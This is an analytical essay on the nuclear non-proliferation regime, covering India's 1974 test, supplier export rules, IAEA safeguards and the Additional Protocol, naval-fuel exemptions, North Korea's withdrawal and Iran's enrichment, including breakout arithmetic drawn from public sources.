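The American response was divided. On the day of the test, Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Rush cabled the American mission at the IAEA that India had contravened the terms of the heavy-water sale. Schneider's cable to London, *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), was more cautious. He wrote that the two governments disagreed about what the clause meant and that he found "no dissimulation" in India's public statements, because Indira Gandhi had mentioned studies of nuclear explosives the year before. The Nixon administration publicly held that India had violated no agreement with the United States, according to *The Legacy of India's Nuclear Weapons Test* (Hafeez, 2024).

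Some officials thought this silence was dangerous. A memorandum of 12 August 1974 on the Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974) argued that Washington had to raise CIRUS with India because other potential nuclear states were watching. American officials were still unsure whether India had made the plutonium using American heavy water, which the United States had sold on a promise of peaceful use without keeping any means of checking where it went.

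The American interpretation also had a legal weakness. The United States had announced it ten years after signing the heavy-water contract, and one party cannot normally add a term to a contract by declaring how it interprets the existing ones. American officials had meanwhile promoted peaceful nuclear explosions at home and written them into the NPT. But India knew well before 1974 how both suppliers interpreted the pledges, and it kept their reactor and heavy water.

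India's defence depended on its claim that the test had a peaceful purpose. In 1997 Ramanna, who had led the team, said of the device that "a bomb is a bomb" and that the test "was not all that peaceful". If he was right, India broke its pledges even on its own reading of them. Sarkar gives some reason to doubt him, since India did not begin turning the device into a usable arsenal until the late 1980s. Weiss in effect replies that the work never stopped, because as early as 1981 India made the plutonium core for at least one of the bombs it tested in 1998. Hafeez, who works at an institute in Islamabad, adds that India has never tried to use a nuclear explosive for digging or mining.

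None of this evidence was available in 1974, and better inspection would not have supplied it. Inspectors at Trombay could have measured how much plutonium India separated, but not what Indian leaders meant to do with an explosive made from it. If India had pledged not to make nuclear explosives of any kind, inspectors could have checked its compliance without having to judge its leaders' intentions.

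### The suppliers change their terms

The main nuclear exporters began meeting in London soon after the test, in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. According to Dean Rust, a former American arms control official interviewed for ADST, an American archive of diplomats' oral histories, seven states took part at first. They met in near secrecy for 18 months because they expected developing countries to accuse them of forming a cartel. They wanted common rules so that buyers could no longer play sellers against each other for weaker conditions.

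The group's guidelines, published in 1978, closed the gap that India had used. A buyer's government must explicitly promise not to use the supplied items for any nuclear explosive device, and the IAEA must safeguard those items. The guidelines are not legally binding, since each member applies them through its own export controls.

These first rules still let a country run a safeguarded civil programme beside an unsafeguarded military one. Inspectors could track every gram of imported uranium while the country's engineers used what they had learned from the civil programme in the military one. Suppliers responded by demanding full-scope safeguards, which require a non-nuclear-weapon state to open all its nuclear facilities and material to the IAEA before it can buy any nuclear goods. The United States wrote this condition into its Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, and the suppliers'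 group adopted it in the early 1990s. Members of the NPT already met it, but India refused to.

The change affected Tarapur, a power station that the United States had built and promised to fuel for 30 years. Washington had briefly held up fuel after the 1974 test and resumed deliveries once India gave further assurances. The 1978 act then gave President Carter a short grace period to try to persuade India to accept full-scope safeguards. India refused, and deliveries ended. India protested that the United States had broken its promise, and the complaint was partly fair, since Congress had changed the conditions of a contract already in force. France supplied the station until 1993, when it too began to require full-scope safeguards, and India later turned to China for fuel.

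Weiss concludes that these restrictions considerably slowed India's nuclear power programme but did not lead its governments to consider giving up the weapons programme. In May 1998 India tested five more devices, this time openly as weapons.

### The 2008 waiver

President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced in July 2005 that they would reopen civil nuclear trade. Congress exempted India from the full-scope requirement in American law, and in September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, waived its own. India agreed to separate its civil facilities from its military ones and to put the civil ones under IAEA safeguards. Its 2006 separation plan listed as civil 14 of the 22 power reactors it had built or was building. Six of those were already under safeguards or due to be, so the plan added eight. India kept its weapons and the sole right to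 decide whether future reactors would count as civil.

Supporters of the deal argued that it capped the weapons programme. They cited the penalties India would face for another test, the new inspections, and India's promise to close CIRUS, which according to Dawn had made much of its weapons plutonium. Weiss rejects each point, arguing that India remains free to test, no longer needed CIRUS, and kept its breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium suitable for weapons, outside safeguards. CIRUS ran until 2010, half a century after India promised to use it peacefully, and no inspector had enforced that promise.

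His most serious objection concerns uranium. India has limited ore, which had to supply both its power stations and its bombs. Once it could import fuel for the safeguarded reactors, it could reserve the domestic ore for military use. The arsenal could therefore gain even if all the imported fuel stayed in peaceful use. It is uncertain how far India has taken advantage of this. The Arms Control Association put the arsenal at about 164 warheads in March 2023, but that figure alone does not show how many India would have built without the waiver.

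The deal's energy benefit is clearer. The Centre for Air Power Studies' *Nuclear Security Newsletter* (2022), published in India, says the deal allowed the country to expand reactor capacity with imported fuel, and lists purchase agreements with Russia, Canada, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan.

The charge that the suppliers rewarded a non-member is hard to rebut, because India gained access to the trade open to NPT members without giving up nuclear weapons or accepting inspection of all its nuclear material. *The Times of India*, which Weiss quotes, wrote in 2007 that the deal would let India "have its cake and eat it too". The suppliers insisted that they had set no precedent, but Hafeez objects that exceptions made for political convenience weaken the rules for everyone. India did not gain quite everything that members have, since the G8 industrial powers agreed in 2009 to withhold enrichment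 and reprocessing technology from states outside the treaty.

The waiver is easiest to defend when compared with the realistic alternatives. Three decades of restrictions had not brought India into the treaty, and eight more reactors under inspection are better than none. But while safeguards in a country without nuclear weapons help to show that no bomb programme exists, in India they show only that particular reactors and fuel stay civil. That assurance still has some value to a seller such as Canada, which had no IAEA inspectors at CIRUS to provide it in 1974.

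## Undeclared sites, naval fuel and withdrawal

India never joined the NPT, so its nuclear test provides little evidence of how well the treaty's inspections work. Iraq is a better example. It ratified the treaty in 1969, accepted IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material and ran research reactors under inspection at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre south of Baghdad. In the 1980s it also built a secret enrichment programme, which the agency uncovered only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

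### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq relied mainly on electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets to bend a beam of uranium ions so that the lighter ions separate from the heavier ones. The United States had used the method for the Hiroshima bomb, then dropped it as wasteful and published much of the technique, and few people expected anyone to revive it. Iraqi engineers developed the machines at Tuwaitha, close to the buildings that inspectors visited, and were installing them at Tarmiyah, north of Baghdad, when the war began. Another team worked on centrifuges with help from German engineers.

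Some of Iraq's uranium came from a phosphate plant at Al Qaim. The International Atomic Energy Agency did not account for this uranium because its safeguards exempted ore processing. Iraq broke its safeguards agreement at the next step, when it purified the material in an undeclared plant.

Under the safeguards in place at the time, Iraq gave the agency a list of its nuclear material, and inspectors counted fuel elements, checked seals and compared the results with the list. Routine visits covered only agreed points inside declared facilities. Inspectors could therefore establish that nothing on the list was missing, but not that the list was complete. The standard agreement let the agency request a special inspection elsewhere, but the agency had never used that power to look for an undeclared site and had little information about where to look.

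In August 1990, soon after invading Kuwait, Iraq also began a crash plan to make a single bomb by the following spring, using highly enriched uranium from its declared French and Soviet research-reactor fuel. Inspectors came roughly every six months, and Iraq planned to process the fuel between visits, so they might not have noticed the loss until after the bomb was ready. Coalition bombing stopped the work in January 1991 before Iraq had processed any of the fuel, and the IAEA later accounted for all of it. The plan came to light only in 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan.

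The secret magnets are weak evidence against the civilian-use exemption. The crash plan is much stronger evidence, because it depended entirely on fuel that Iraq held lawfully for research. Iraqi scientists had also put undeclared uranium into a safeguarded reactor and separated a few grams of plutonium from it. The quantity was trivial, but the experiment gave them practice in reprocessing.

### The Additional Protocol

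Some flaws in safeguards could be fixed without new law. In 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors reaffirmed the agency's right to conduct special inspections at undeclared sites. It also asked states to submit the design of a new plant as soon as they decided to build it, rather than only 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

Anything further required each state's consent. In May 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. A state that adopts it must tell the agency about its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research (even if no nuclear material is involved), its factories for centrifuge parts, every building on a nuclear site, its exports of specialised equipment and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces for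 traces of uranium and plutonium, because enrichment and reprocessing shed particles that are very hard to clean away.

Under these rules Iraq would have had to describe the buildings next to its reactors at Tuwaitha and let inspectors into them at short notice. It could still have lied about Tarmiyah, because the protocol doesn't let inspectors search anywhere they like, and they need some lead to find a site far from any declared one. But a government has to keep many more statements consistent under the protocol, so the agency has many more ways to catch a false one.

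South Korea provides some evidence that this works. After its protocol entered into force in 2004, it disclosed nuclear experiments that it had never reported. The IAEA's director general said at the time that they included uranium enrichment and plutonium separation, and called the failure to report "a matter of serious concern", according to Rauf (2026), a former agency official. The amounts were far too small for a weapon, but ordinary safeguards had missed the work for about two decades.

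The protocol stayed voluntary because the Board could not rewrite agreements that states had already signed. The NPT requires members to accept safeguards but does not mention the protocol, which did not exist in 1968. Many non-aligned governments also refused to make it compulsory, arguing that they had met their own obligations while the nuclear powers had not disarmed. More than 140 states have adopted it anyway. Brazil, which has enrichment plants and wants a nuclear submarine, has long declined to do so.

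The Additional Protocol is voluntary, so it works least well in the states that most need monitoring. Iran applied it from December 2003 to February 2006 and again from January 2016 to February 2021 (IAEA, 2025), and the agency lost the extra access each time Iran stopped. Suppliers can make the protocol a condition of sale, but that has no effect on a state that builds its own plants.

### Paragraph 14

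The second gap comes from the wording of the NPT. Article II bans nuclear explosives, but Article III requires safeguards only on material in peaceful activities. A submarine reactor is military but not an explosive, so the treaty neither bans it nor requires anyone to inspect its fuel. Carlson (2021), who ran Australia's safeguards office for two decades, notes that inspectors may therefore be unable to check the material that fuels a warship, even though the weapons ban covers all the nuclear material in a member state.

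States dealt with this when they negotiated the standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, in an IAEA committee that began work in 1970. According to the VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna, the director general had already proposed in his opening note to the committee that safeguards should not apply to material in non-peaceful activities. *Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (Rauf, 2025) gives Italy and West Germany the main credit for getting the provision into the final text. Nuclear ships were a realistic prospect at the time, as West Germany and Japan both developed reactors for civilian vessels in the 1960s and 1970s (Philippe, 2014).

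Under the resulting paragraph 14, the state must tell the IAEA what it intends, show that it is not breaking any promise to use the material only peacefully, and promise not to use the material in an explosive. The two sides then agree on how long, or in what circumstances, safeguards will not apply. The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, and safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The arrangement must not require the agency to approve the military activity or learn its secrets.

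These conditions suited a navy but left inspectors in a weak position. The text requires a state to report how much fuel it has withdrawn, but does not specify how anyone will check the report while the fuel is at sea. Canada announced a plan to buy nuclear submarines in 1987, which would have tested the procedure, but cancelled the plan two years later. Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report* reported that by November 2026 no country had concluded an arrangement, though three were negotiating one.

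| | Australia | Brazil | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Weapon-grade uranium | Low-enriched uranium | Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or less |
| Where the fuel comes from | Britain or the United States, inside sealed reactors | Brazil's own mines and plants | Imported uranium, made into fuel in South Korea |
| Formal step towards IAEA talks | September 2021 | December 2021 | September 2026 |
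| First submarine expected | Early 2030s | 2037 | Launch in the mid-2030s |

### Australia, Brazil and South Korea

Australia will get its submarines under AUKUS, a pact it announced with Britain and the United States in 2021. It will first acquire complete vessels and later build its own around power units that arrive welded shut. The IAEA's director general reported in *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) that Australia had supplied early designs for its new facilities and that inspectors had visited a naval base and collected environmental samples. Australia and the agency were still discussing how to verify the fuel before the exemption starts, how long the exemption lasts and when ordinary safeguards resume, and they had not finished by November 2026.

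Brazil's project is the oldest. It began in 1979, and the navy has moved the completion date from 2024 to 2037 because of delays and budget cuts, according to Correio Braziliense's *Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear* (2026). The navy is still assembling a prototype reactor on land. Brazil negotiates under a different text, Article 13 of an agreement that it and Argentina share with the IAEA. The IAEA (2024) describes the aim as "special procedures" for material under safeguards, which sounds stricter than removing it from safeguards. Brazil had made its first proposal by mid-2022, according to its paper to NPT members, published by the United Nations. It worries that inspectors would learn sensitive design details, the disclosure problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe.

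A Brazilian submarine would also help to sustain a fuel industry. RTP's *Lula da Silva defende enriquecimento de urânio no Brasil para fins pacíficos* reports that President Lula, visiting the navy's enrichment laboratory in August 2026, said the submarine mattered partly so that Brazil could enrich uranium for peaceful purposes and sell it abroad. This means that the same centrifuges serve both a civil and a military programme, in a country without the Additional Protocol. The remark isn't evidence of a weapons plan, and Brazil's constitution restricts nuclear activity to peaceful ends.

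South Korea has moved fastest. President Trump approved its plan to build attack submarines after a summit in October 2025. The same agreement committed Washington to support a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea (quoted in International Panel on Fissile Materials, *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors*, 2025). American governments had previously tried to keep Seoul from acquiring either (Davenport, *South Korea Announces Plans for Nuclear-Powered Submarines*, 2026). Seoul published its basic plan in May 2026 and formally told the IAEA in September that it wanted an arrangement under Article 14 of its safeguards agreement, the equivalent of paragraph 14. Technical talks opened on 8 October and will continue through 2027.

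South Korea does not yet have fuel for its nuclear submarine project. Its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States covers only civil uses, so Seoul wants a separate military agreement. By early November the two governments had held only one vice-ministerial consultation involving the South Korean foreign ministry, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (2026). A former South Korean vice defence minister told the newspaper that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections might bring more non-proliferation conditions.

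Dependence on a foreign supplier gives the inspectors some leverage. A senior South Korean official told Korea JoongAng Daily that Washington would not provide nuclear material if the IAEA talks went badly. Brazil mines and enriches its own uranium, so no supplier can apply the same pressure.

### The dispute over precedent

Critics of AUKUS worry more about what other states will ask for afterwards than about Australia building a bomb. Once one state has taken fuel out of safeguards on certain terms, the next can demand the same terms and may be harder to trust. Philippe named Iran and Brazil among the countries whose naval plans caused concern in 2014. Rauf adds that the agency would lose "continuity of knowledge", its unbroken record of where material has been and in what quantity. A gap in that record is hard to repair because a correct final balance does not show what happened to the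 material during the gap.

A critical paper that the IAEA circulated in 2023 put the AUKUS fuel at two tonnes or more of highly enriched uranium. Another, circulated in 2024, put it at four tonnes, enough for 160 explosive devices. That works out to 25 kilograms a device, the quantity of uranium-235 that the agency uses as its benchmark for a first bomb. Neither estimate is official, and the gap between them shows how little the public knows about the reactors.

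Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, answers that nothing leaves safeguards automatically. Under the alternative he describes in VOA's *핵잠 속 핵물질, 어떻게 검증하나*, inspectors would verify the fuel's composition before it goes into the reactor, rely on seals and surveillance while the submarine is in service, and be present when the navy dismantles the reactor and disposes of the fuel. Two independent devices, preferably of different kinds, would cover each route by which material could leave, so that a single failure or act of tampering would be noticed. Fresh fuel waiting on shore could stay under ordinary safeguards. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, says in The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine program poses no proliferation concerns* that the uranium returning to harbour must match what left.

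This is convincing as engineering, especially for Australia. Australia's fuel would be the most useful for a bomb but also the hardest to reach, because someone would have to cut open a welded reactor in a vessel that allies and inspectors expect to see again. South Korea's fuel would be less dangerous but would pass through a South Korean factory. If Seoul later enriched the uranium at home, little further enrichment would bring it to weapon grade. A plant that starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium has to remove about 965 of the 993 unwanted atoms to reach 20 per cent, and only about 27 more to reach 90. The fuel plants on land therefore need closer monitoring than the submarines, and Heinonen recommends near-real-time accounting for any enrichment plant.

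The reply is weaker legally, because Heinonen's measures depend on the state's agreement, while paragraph 14 entitles the state to keep military secrets and doesn't list the checks it must accept. The AUKUS governments promised in 2023 to set "the strongest precedent". By November 2025 they were also rejecting a "one size fits all" model because naval programmes differ (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*). Both positions are reasonable, but together they weaken the case for relying on a good first example. If Australia's terms need not bind the next state, a government whose intentions are in doubt can decline the strict parts and still cite Australia as proof that the exemption is available.

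Governments also disagree about who should set the terms of submarine safeguards. China has argued that all IAEA members should. It made this argument about South Korea at the Board on 18 November 2026, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*, and the United States replied that the agency already has authority to negotiate with each state. Britain had given the same reply for AUKUS two months earlier, in the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026). It also promised that the finished arrangement would go to the Board for "appropriate action", which leaves open whether the Board could refuse it. China has a military interest in stopping submarines that would operate near its coast, but a Board vote on the first arrangement would still give other members more reason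 to accept it as fair.

### North Korea's plutonium

A state that finds these rules too tight can also leave the treaty, as North Korea did in 2003. It had started building a small reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, around 1980 and presented it as an experimental power station. The reactor resembled Britain's Calder Hall, whose design was public. Like India's CIRUS, it ran on natural uranium, but it used graphite in place of imported heavy water. Such reactors also produce plutonium well suited to weapons. Their fuel corrodes if stored under water for long, which gave North Korea a civil reason to build a reprocessing plant.

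North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, after the Soviet Union promised it power reactors in return. This is a clear case of a state joining the treaty for civil benefits, though the Soviet Union never delivered the reactors. North Korea delayed its safeguards agreement until 1992, more than four years past the deadline. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in one operation in 1990.

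The IAEA tested that claim by chemically analyzing samples from the plant. One isotope of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, and reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when someone last purified the plutonium. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste that North Korea said came from the same operation. North Korea had evidently separated more than it declared, but inspectors could not tell whether the undeclared amount was a few grams or enough for a bomb.

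In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites that seemed to hold undeclared waste, after seeing American satellite photographs of them. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it was leaving the treaty. After talks with the United States, it suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 the two countries signed a deal under which North Korea froze the Yongbyon plants, with IAEA monitoring, in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors less suited to making weapons plutonium.

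The Agreed Framework collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme and stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 January 2003. It then separated plutonium from the fuel rods that had been in storage since 1994. It tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006.

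Inspections worked better in North Korea than in Iraq, since the IAEA caught a false declaration within months of its first visit. But this did not recover the plutonium, and the stored fuel stayed in the country throughout the freeze. The case also counts against the civilian-use exemption, because the NPT let North Korea finish, run and keep a national reactor of a kind that the 1946 plan would have forbidden. Foreign help under Article IV contributed little to the reactor, however, because North Korea had begun building it before joining the treaty and worked from a published design.

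### Article X and civil goods after exit

Article X lets a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council, and explain what those events are. Nobody has the power to reject the explanation. When North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, it cited American military exercises and the agency's demand for a special inspection. Britain, Russia and the United States, the treaty's depositaries, questioned whether these qualified as extraordinary events.

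In 2003 North Korea claimed that it had served all but one day of its withdrawal notice in 1993, so its withdrawal would take effect the next day. Many members disputed this, and review conferences have avoided ruling on whether North Korea is still a party.

Withdrawal is a harder problem, because a standard safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state belongs to the NPT. A member could buy reactors, train engineers and build an enrichment plant under inspection, then leave lawfully and run the same plant with no inspectors. Older safeguards agreements, which cover particular items supplied from abroad, do not end when a state withdraws, and they offered a model for reform.

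After North Korea left the NPT, France, Germany and other European governments proposed that civil material and equipment a state acquired as a member should stay under safeguards and be used only for peaceful purposes after it withdraws. They reasoned that a state receives these goods because it has promised not to build weapons, and should not keep them if it drops that promise. In 2009 the Security Council adopted part of the idea in Resolution 1887. It urged exporters to require that safeguards continue on supplied goods if the buyer ends its safeguards agreement, and encouraged them to reserve the right to take the goods back. It also affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former IAEA safeguards chief, wanted the Council to go further and adopt a binding rule in advance that any state caught violating its safeguards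 agreement must accept safeguards that survive withdrawal.

NPT members have never adopted such a rule for everyone. Opponents regard withdrawal as a sovereign right and object that new conditions would amend the treaty without going through its amendment process. Article X gives them some support, since it requires only notice and an explanation from a state that leaves. The proposal is easier to defend as a condition of sale, because a buyer that dislikes the condition can refuse the reactor. In that form it would restrain a state that depends on foreign fuel and parts, and would matter if Iran carried out its threats to leave. It would have done little about Yongbyon, which North Korea built itself.

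A longer notice period, which drafters of AI agreements can also choose, would give other governments more time to respond to a withdrawal, but they had enough time when North Korea withdrew in 2003. The IAEA referred North Korea to the Security Council that February, but China and Russia opposed sanctions. The Council first ordered North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons on 14 October 2006, almost four years after the withdrawal and five days after the first test.

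## Iran: enrichment claimed as a right

Unlike North Korea, which left the NPT to build its bomb, Iran has stayed in the treaty. By June 2025 it had come within weeks of weapon-grade uranium by running plants that inspectors regularly visited. Iran signed the NPT on the day it opened for signature, 1 July 1968, under the shah, an American ally. His government planned some twenty power reactors and bought a share in Eurodif, an enrichment company based in France. After the revolution of 1979 Iran received no uranium from Eurodif, and Iranian governments have cited this ever since as a reason not to rely on foreign fuel. In the late 1980s Iran began secretly buying centrifuge designs and parts from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist.

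### The sites exposed in 2002

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, revealed that Iran was building an underground enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. IAEA inspectors first visited Natanz in February 2003 and found halls meant for about 50,000 centrifuges.

The secret construction at Natanz probably broke no rule. Iran's arrangements with the agency still required it to submit plant designs only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, and none had arrived yet. Iran's breaches involved older, smaller-scale work. It had imported 1.8 tonnes of uranium from China in 1991 without reporting it, tested centrifuges with some of this uranium in a Tehran workshop, and separated a small amount of plutonium in a Tehran laboratory. All of this would have been lawful if Iran had reported the material and declared the sites.

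On 24 September 2005 the IAEA's Board found that Iran's "many failures and breaches" of its safeguards agreement constituted non-compliance. According to Dawn's *Main points of IAEA resolution on Iran* (2005), the failures were in reporting nuclear material and its processing and use, and in declaring the facilities involved. Enrichment itself was not among them. The IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005) records 22 votes in favour, one against and 12 abstentions. Venezuela cast the only vote against, and the Arms Control Association noted that every other non-aligned member of the Board either supported the resolution or abstained. These governments had the most to lose from a narrow reading of Article IV, and most of them evidently did not think that a vote against concealment threatened their rights under it.

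Iran has always argued that Article IV covers enrichment. This is a good reply to anyone who calls enrichment illegal in itself, but it does not excuse hiding the work.

In July 2006 the Security Council, with the votes of Russia and China, ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, a legal obligation that applied to Iran alone. Iran refused, and for the next decade its declared enrichment complied with the text of the NPT but breached the Council's orders. In September 2009 Iran also admitted to a second enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom, days before Western leaders announced that they knew of it. Iran had earlier accepted the stricter rule on early notice of new plants, then tried to withdraw its acceptance in 2007. The agency holds that a state cannot withdraw unilaterally.

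### The enrichment arithmetic

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. Suppose a plant turns $F$ kilograms of feed into $P$ kilograms of product and $W$ kilograms of waste, and that the fractions of uranium-235 in them are $x_F$, $x_P$ and $x_W$. The separative work is

$$S = P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

Physicists chose the function $V$ so that a given centrifuge does about the same amount of work in a year regardless of how enriched its feed is. The quantities of feed and waste follow from conservation of mass: $F = P + W$ and $F x_F = P x_P + W x_W$.

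Producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent takes 218 kilograms of natural uranium (0.711 per cent) and about 193 units of separative work, if the waste is at 0.3 per cent. The table shows how far along this process each intermediate enrichment level is.

| Uranium-235 (per cent) | Kilograms needed for 1 kg at 90 per cent | Work already done (units) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
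| 0.711 (natural) | 218 | 0 | 0% |
| 3.67 | 26.6 | 124 | 64% |
| 5 | 19.1 | 137 | 71% |
| 20 | 4.6 | 174 | 90% |
| 60 | 1.5 | 188 | 98% |
| 90 | 1 | 193 | 100% |

Most of the enrichment work is done in the early stages because the centrifuges must process much more uranium then. An initial 218 kilograms of uranium yields one and a half kilograms enriched to 60 per cent.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent when Israel attacked in June 2025. If all of it was at 60 per cent, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the agency's 25-kilogram benchmark for a first bomb. Enriching one bomb's worth of this stock to 90 per cent takes about 126 separative work units. Each of Iran's more advanced IR-6 centrifuges performs perhaps five units a year, so a group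 of 174 would need less than eight weeks, or under four if its operators left the waste at 20 per cent uranium-235. The same machines would need about six years if they started from natural uranium. These estimates exclude the time Iran would still need to turn the gas into metal and build a working device.

The formula also shows why a plant's size is a poor guide to its purpose. Enriching a year's fuel for one large power reactor takes roughly 100,000 units of work, while enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,400. A plant that could supply only about a twentieth of one reactor's fuel could therefore produce enough material for a bomb every year. A treaty that exempted small enrichment plants would exempt those that make the least sense for electricity production.

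### The limits of 2015

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The agreement set numerical limits on enrichment that Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not contain.

| | Before the deal | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | Up to 20 per cent, until early 2014 | 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
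| Enriched stock | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg as uranium gas (about 203 kg of uranium) | 15 years |
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich | 10 years |
| Fordow | An enrichment plant | No uranium on site | 15 years |

Iran also removed the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak, applied the Additional Protocol and let inspectors monitor its centrifuge workshops.

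The Obama administration said that the limits lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Iran's permitted stock would have saved it about 900 of the 5,400 units that a first bomb requires. The first-generation machines it could run did about 0.9 units a year each, or about 4,600 in total, so the remaining work would have taken just under a year. The cap on the stock accounted for much of that time, since with about 740 kilograms of the same 3.67 per cent uranium, the same machines would have needed only five months.

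The negotiators avoided the dispute over Article IV by affirming Iran's right to peaceful nuclear energy and permitting limited enrichment without calling enrichment a right. This let Iran claim that the deal recognized a right to enrich, and let the United States deny it. But the limits were temporary. President Obama conceded in April 2015 that by about the thirteenth year Iran's breakout time would have shrunk almost to zero. The deal gained time, but critics who wanted a permanent ban were correct that it would eventually leave Iran free to enrich on any scale under inspection.

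### From 3.67 to 60 per cent

President Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran kept to them for another year. In July 2019 it exceeded the caps on its uranium stockpile and enrichment level, and that November it resumed enrichment at Fordow. It started enriching to 20 per cent in January 2021. In February it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the rule on early notice of new plants. In April, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, it began enriching to 60 per cent. A senior Pentagon official told Congress in early 2023 that Iran could produce enough material for one bomb in about 12 days.

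None of these enrichment levels breached the NPT, which sets no ceiling. They exceeded the limits in the 2015 deal, but the deal was a political commitment, and Iran argued that its terms allowed Iran to stop complying once the United States had stopped. The UN Security Council's orders to suspend enrichment had lapsed in January 2016. From 2019 to 2025, Iran moved closer to being able to build a bomb, using declared plants where inspectors weighed the enriched uranium and had verified all but eight of the 440.9 kilograms.

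Iran's civil explanation for enriching uranium to 60 per cent is weak. Its only working nuclear power station, Bushehr, burns Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent (JNS, *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material*, 2026), and the Tehran research reactor uses fuel enriched to 20 per cent. Iranian officials said in 2021 that the 60 per cent uranium was for medical isotopes, but the IAEA reported in June 2026 that the plant that would extract them was not processing any uranium targets. Iran is the only non-nuclear-weapon member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to have accumulated uranium enriched to this level.

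### The finding of June 2025

Iran's safeguards breaches in these years were a separate matter. According to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025), the IAEA investigated Iran's covert work from 2002 to 2015, paused, and opened another major inquiry in 2019. Inspectors found uranium particles at sites Iran had never declared and received no credible explanation for them.

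On 12 June 2025, the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities (*NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). It cited the agency's conclusion that three sites had belonged to an "undeclared, structured programme" that lasted until the early 2000s. At one of them, Turquzabad, Iran kept unknown nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from 2009 to 2018, then moved it, and nobody outside Iran knows where it went. As in 2005, the violation was the failure to declare. The Board mentioned the uranium enriched to 60 per cent only in the preamble, as a "serious concern".

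According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, the IAEA report contains clear evidence of safeguards violations but no evidence of a current illicit programme. DW reported that Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against the resolution, while 11 of the Board's 35 members abstained and two did not vote. Iran replied that it would open another enrichment site.

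### Strikes, sanctions and a second war

Israel attacked the next day and continued to strike nuclear and other sites until 24 June. On 22 June the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. UN News (2025) reported that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, replied that a domestic law did not alter Iran's obligations under the treaty.

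On 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on steps towards renewed inspection of all declared sites. Britain, France and Germany had already triggered "snapback", a procedure from 2015 that restores the old UN sanctions unless the Security Council votes to keep them lifted, so that no permanent member can shield Iran with a veto. The sanctions and the Council's ban on enrichment returned on 28 September, though Russia and China deny that the restoration is valid. According to JNS, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council said in October that snapback had voided the Cairo agreement. Davenport (2025) reports in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that Iran formally cancelled the agreement on 20 November, after the Board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium.

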